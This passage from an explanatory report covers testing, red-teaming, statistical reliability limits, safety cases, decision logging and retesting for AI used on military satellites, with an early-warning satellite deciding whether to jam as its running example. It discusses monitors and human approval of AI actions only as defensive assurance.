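The reviewer with separate data cuts the loss from jamming by almost 90 percent, but this is still worse than never jamming, which has a loss of 200. Jamming becomes the better choice only when engineers also repair the catalogue. The catalogue therefore matters most in this example, but testing the model, the sensor or the reviewer alone would not have shown this.

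### Building up to a joint test

Testers still begin by measuring the false alarms, missed detections, calibration and response time of each channel separately, so they can later tell whether a joint failure comes from one weak channel or from how the channels interact.

Next, testers deliberately inject faults, such as flipped bits in the model's weights, a frozen sensor reading, a shifted clock or a delayed message. Many of these faults should leave the component running but producing wrong outputs, a possibility DART's team had not analysed. Some should enter after the software has merged the sensor data, because that is where the faulty chip corrupted messages in 1980.

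Before injecting each fault, the testers write down which defence should respond and how quickly, because otherwise they may be tempted to accept whatever the system does. They also run the same scenarios without faults to count needless interventions. If the system catches 190 of 200 injected faults, the 95 percent detection rate applies only to those 200 faults.

Disturbing several channels at once takes more planning, because eight kinds of fault make 28 pairs and 56 groups of three. Testers can start with combinations that a single cause would produce, then add ones an attacker might choose, such as dazzling a telescope while the radar is down for repair. In the running example, deliberately corrupting the catalogue would expose the shared error immediately, whereas the error appears only once in 500 random harmless approaches.

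An independent team then tries to deceive the whole system, including the reviewers. The team should not answer to the designers, and it needs whatever an adversary could plausibly obtain, perhaps including a copy of the model. It might simulate a decoy with the right heat and radar echo, or provoke alerts until staff stop believing them. Khlaaf and West warn that AI developers have loosened the definitions of established safety terms, including "red-teaming", the usual name for such exercises. A report on the exercise should therefore state what access the team had, how long it had and how many attempts it made, as well as the outcome.

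The last rehearsal on the ground is for loss of contact. NASA's *HR-39*, a handbook page for crewed spacecraft, calls for the flight operations team to join simulations of abnormal conditions and for developers to test recovery from faults. For the early-warning satellite, testers could cut the link just after the software asks for permission to jam an object. They would check that the satellite keeps its permission to move and gains no new permissions. They should then restore the link and check how the software handles a late reply. An approval that arrives 40 minutes after the request may no longer fit the situation, so approvals need an expiry time.

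### From simulation to a satellite

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes how to move testing from a computer to orbit. It starts from a deadlock in which nobody trusts AI control enough to do the thorough testing needed to trust it. Most of the team work at the Aerospace Corporation, and one member is at the Air Force Research Laboratory, where Hobbs previously led related research.

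| Stage | What testers add | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | The AI and textbook equations of motion | Basic mistakes and rare combinations of conditions |
| Detailed simulation | A model of the actual spacecraft | Unexpected interactions between subsystems |
| Processor in the loop | The flight processor | Errors in timing and software interfaces |
| Hardware in the loop | Control boards, sensors or reaction wheels | Effects of real equipment |
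| Robotic emulation | Robot arms, drones or low-friction tables that copy the spacecraft's motion | Effects of real noise, especially on cameras |
| Orbital test | The spacecraft in space | Differences from every earlier stage |

At each stage, the AI's commands change the simulated or real motion, which changes the AI's next input. Hobbs and colleagues call this closed-loop testing and contrast it with the common practice of playing recorded data to the software. Recorded data can show that a program runs, but not what happens after it makes a poor decision. They also recommend early tests with human operators, including how people and software hand authority to each other.

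The trial used a neural network to choose where a small satellite should point. The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a set direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. Before the flight, the team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the processor and eight with added hardware. The processor tests exposed an error in the pointing calculation and showed that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns.

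In orbit, the network turned the sensor away as the Sun approached and kept to the 45-degree limit. The satellite's orientation usually stayed within 5 degrees of the simulated one, with the largest differences after big turns. Hobbs and colleagues made this comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions, so it was not a forecast, but it does support the accuracy of their simulations for this task.

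The team also tried a watchdog, a statistical model that monitors the network's internal activity and predicts whether the network will meet its requirements. On data from the flight, the predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds. The satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds, so the watchdog gave almost six minutes of warning. But the conflict between the target and the Sun was foreseeable and resembled cases in the watchdog's training data, so the result doesn't show that the watchdog would detect a damaged sensor or a deception.

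The trial leaves out much of what a joint test needs. The team has not yet injected faults into the hardware tests, and it skipped robotic emulation because the task did not involve interpreting sensor data. It left the run-time monitor's performance for a later paper.

The AI on a military satellite could start in orbit by making recommendations that nobody carries out, so that staff can compare them with their own decisions. This is safe, but it has the same weakness as testing on recorded data, because the AI's choices don't affect what happens next. The next step would be to let the AI take a reversible action, such as pointing a spare sensor, with a time limit and an operator watching.

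*A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* (2025) recommends phases of this kind and describes a scale that rates technical readiness and trust separately, each from 1 to 9. A project with high trust and low readiness may give the software critical work too early, while too little trust in software that is ready wastes a capable system.

### How much a clean record proves

Let p be the probability of failure in one trial. The chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

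(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The same rule gives the earlier figure of about 300 error-free cases for 99 percent accuracy. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million failure-free trials. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. The exact equation is better when there are very few trials. For eight hardware tests without a failure, it gives a bound of about 31 percent.

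The trials also have to be independent. A thousand simulations of one approach with slightly different noise provide much less evidence than simulations of a thousand different approaches.

Testing cannot show that a system is extremely reliable. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and seeing one failure among 10,000 copies running at once would still take 114 years.

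Redundant systems have the same problem, because testers must measure how often the channels fail together. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two programs fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would have about a 92 percent chance of showing no joint failure. Testers who concluded that the programs fail independently would overstate the system's reliability more than 300-fold.

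Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar limit by a different argument. If a program has run for some time without failing, and an observer knows nothing else about it, there is an even chance that it will run for the same time again before its first failure. A thousand hours without failure therefore support a forecast of about another thousand hours, not a million.

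Finding and fixing errors brings diminishing returns, because the most frequent errors tend to appear first. In data that Littlewood and Strigini give for a command and control system, the estimated time to the next failure rose 3.7-fold while total testing time rose almost 12-fold.

Simulation can shorten testing when a system makes decisions infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculate that, if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system making one decision a day could reach their target in about 1.3 years of testing, compared with more than a million years for a system making ten a second. They doubt that this helps much in practice, partly because systems that make decisions less often usually take longer over each one. It might still help in testing a system that judges whether a satellite's approach is hostile, since such approaches are rare and software can simulate them quickly.

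But simulated trials, however many are run, are only as good as the simulator. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the test equipment works properly and whether the program that marks each answer right or wrong can be trusted. DART's simulated receiver measured speed perfectly, so it would have passed any number of such tests.

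A designer can limit the software's authority to what the tests support. About 300 trials without an error are enough if the mission can tolerate one needless small manoeuvre in 100 harmless approaches. No affordable set of realistic trials could show that the software would make at most one wrongful attack in a million such approaches, which is another reason to require human approval for weapons.

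### When the adversary chooses the test

The 3/n rule assumes that future cases resemble the trials, but an adversary deliberately creates cases that differ from them. Littlewood and Strigini explain that, even for ordinary software, test inputs must be statistically representative of real use, and that a program's reliability in one environment does not predict its reliability in another.

If the model misjudges one in a million possible approach paths, three million random trials might well find only a few errors. But an adversary who discovers one of those paths can use it every time, making the failure rate against that adversary close to 100 percent. The adversary can also learn about the threshold by watching whether the satellite moves in response to each approach.

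An independent team's failure to deceive the system should therefore be interpreted differently from a set of random trials without failures. If four people with a copy of the model tried for six weeks and failed, a similar group would probably need at least as much effort to succeed. The result provides little evidence of how the system would perform against a state intelligence service with two years and a stolen catalogue. Designers should repeat the exercise with new people and test every later version against each deception that succeeds.

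### What a structured safety argument adds

Since no single test is enough, a developer can combine the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The developer divides that claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence and assumptions to each.

For the early-warning satellite, the main claim might be that the system will make no more than one needless large manoeuvre in 5,000 harmless approaches. The supporting claims would be that the second sensor rejects most of the model's false alarms and that the reviewer rejects most of the rest. If the developer writes the assumptions beside these claims, a critic can see that both supporting claims depend on the catalogue. Exposing this shared dependence is the main practical benefit, because it is easy to miss in separate test reports.

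The argument can also include non-statistical evidence, such as a mathematical proof that the monitor enforces its speed limit. Littlewood and Strigini caution that a proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. They are also sceptical about a developer's past record. If a method has succeeded in all ten earlier projects and nothing else is known, their formula gives a 1 in 12 chance (about 8 percent) that it will fail in the next one.

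Combining several kinds of evidence justifies more confidence than any one kind alone, but Littlewood and Strigini found the gain too small to demonstrate extreme reliability. In 2011 they recommended stating the developer's confidence in each claim along with the claim. "We are 90 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000" is more useful to a commander than "the system is safe". If the evidence can't support the required figure, officials can delay deployment or openly accept a higher risk.

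Safety cases can also be wrong. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) writes that costly analyses supporting claims of very low accident rates are often wrong, and he does not attribute this to dishonesty. Reviewers should therefore look for evidence against the claim and reward people who find it. Khlaaf and West argue that military AI must meet established risk thresholds. Without such thresholds, a developer could write a tidy argument to justify whatever level of risk the system has.

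### Records from service

Real operations can supply evidence that tests could not, provided someone can reconstruct each decision. Ordinary logs record what happened but often omit the options the software rejected. An opinion article in The Space Review proposes that military contracts require better records, with a demonstration before the government accepts the system.

| Record | What staff can learn from it |
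|---|---|
| Inputs and the confidence assigned to them | Whether poor data or poor judgement caused a mistake |
| Alternatives considered and their scores | Whether the software had a better option |
| Model version and thresholds in force | Which update introduced an error |
| Authority claimed | Whether a person approved the action, delegated it or failed to veto it |

The software has to write these records at the time of the decision. The Space Review's article warns that having another model explain the decision afterwards produces a plausible account instead of a true one. For the running case, staff would also need to record whether the second sensor had a fair chance to detect the object, what the reviewer thought before seeing the AI's answer, and what the object turned out to be.

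Alerts alone give a biased sample because a missed threat produces no alert. Staff can correct for this by re-examining a random sample of the approaches that the model labelled harmless, but the sample would need to be large. In the running case, the model labels about 9,900 approaches harmless. If staff checked 300 of these and found no threats, up to 1 percent of the 9,900, or about 99 approaches, could still be missed threats.

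### Retesting after an update

An update can make old test results misleading. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to fix one error can introduce a worse one, and they see no way to rule this out except to run the new version for a long time without a failure. NASA wants a safety review of every software change in its crewed spacecraft.

Retesting only the updated model is not enough, because a more accurate model can make the system less reliable. Suppose a new version reduces the false alarms in the running case from 100 to 60, but its engineers trained it on images labelled from the catalogue, so 40 of the 60 now come from catalogue errors. The second sensor confirms those 40 and 2 percent of the other 20, so about 40 false alarms get through, compared with 22 before the update.

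After each update, testers should therefore repeat the fault injections and joint tests, rerun every past deception, and check the calibration that the thresholds depend on. They can automate most of the simulations and save the hardware tests for the riskiest scenarios and for final versions, much as Hobbs and colleagues recommend. If the model ever learns on board the satellite, testers will have little time for any of this before the new version takes effect. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how to verify such systems.

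Li and colleagues report that a system on the Chinese satellite BUPT-2 shortened the transmission of software updates by 57 percent on average, installed all of them correctly and could return to an earlier version. That protects against a damaged upload, but a correctly installed model can still make bad decisions. Operators therefore need a rule for when to restore the earlier version, such as a limit on false alarms in the first month.

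### Signs of decay

A defence can weaken even without an update, as sensors age, adversaries adapt and staff change their habits. Either a rise or a fall in the alarm rate can be a warning sign. In the earlier example, the navigation consistency test should reject about 14 healthy measurements a day. If it rejected 40 in a day, a sensor might be drifting or someone might be interfering with it. If it rejected none in a day, the test would probably be broken, because a working test would have only about a one in two million chance of doing so if errors were independent.

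Increased agreement between channels also needs scrutiny. If two models that used to disagree on 5 percent of images now disagree on 0.1 percent, both may have improved, or engineers may have retrained them on the same data, which could make them share errors. Other signs that the defences may have weakened include model confidence scores that no longer match outcomes, more frequent overrides by the run-time monitor, and backups that nobody has switched on for a year.

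Reviewers can become less careful over time as well. If they approve 99 percent of requests in a few seconds each, the software may be excellent or they may have stopped checking. Commanders can find out which by occasionally inserting a known false alert and counting how many reviewers catch it. These alerts need a marker that stops them from reaching other command posts or triggering an action, because a test scenario in the live system caused the alarm of November 1979. If the catch rate has dropped from 90 percent to 30 percent, the number of false alarms that reviewers miss in the running example rises from about 2 to 15, and commanders should withdraw permission for jamming until they have fixed the cause.
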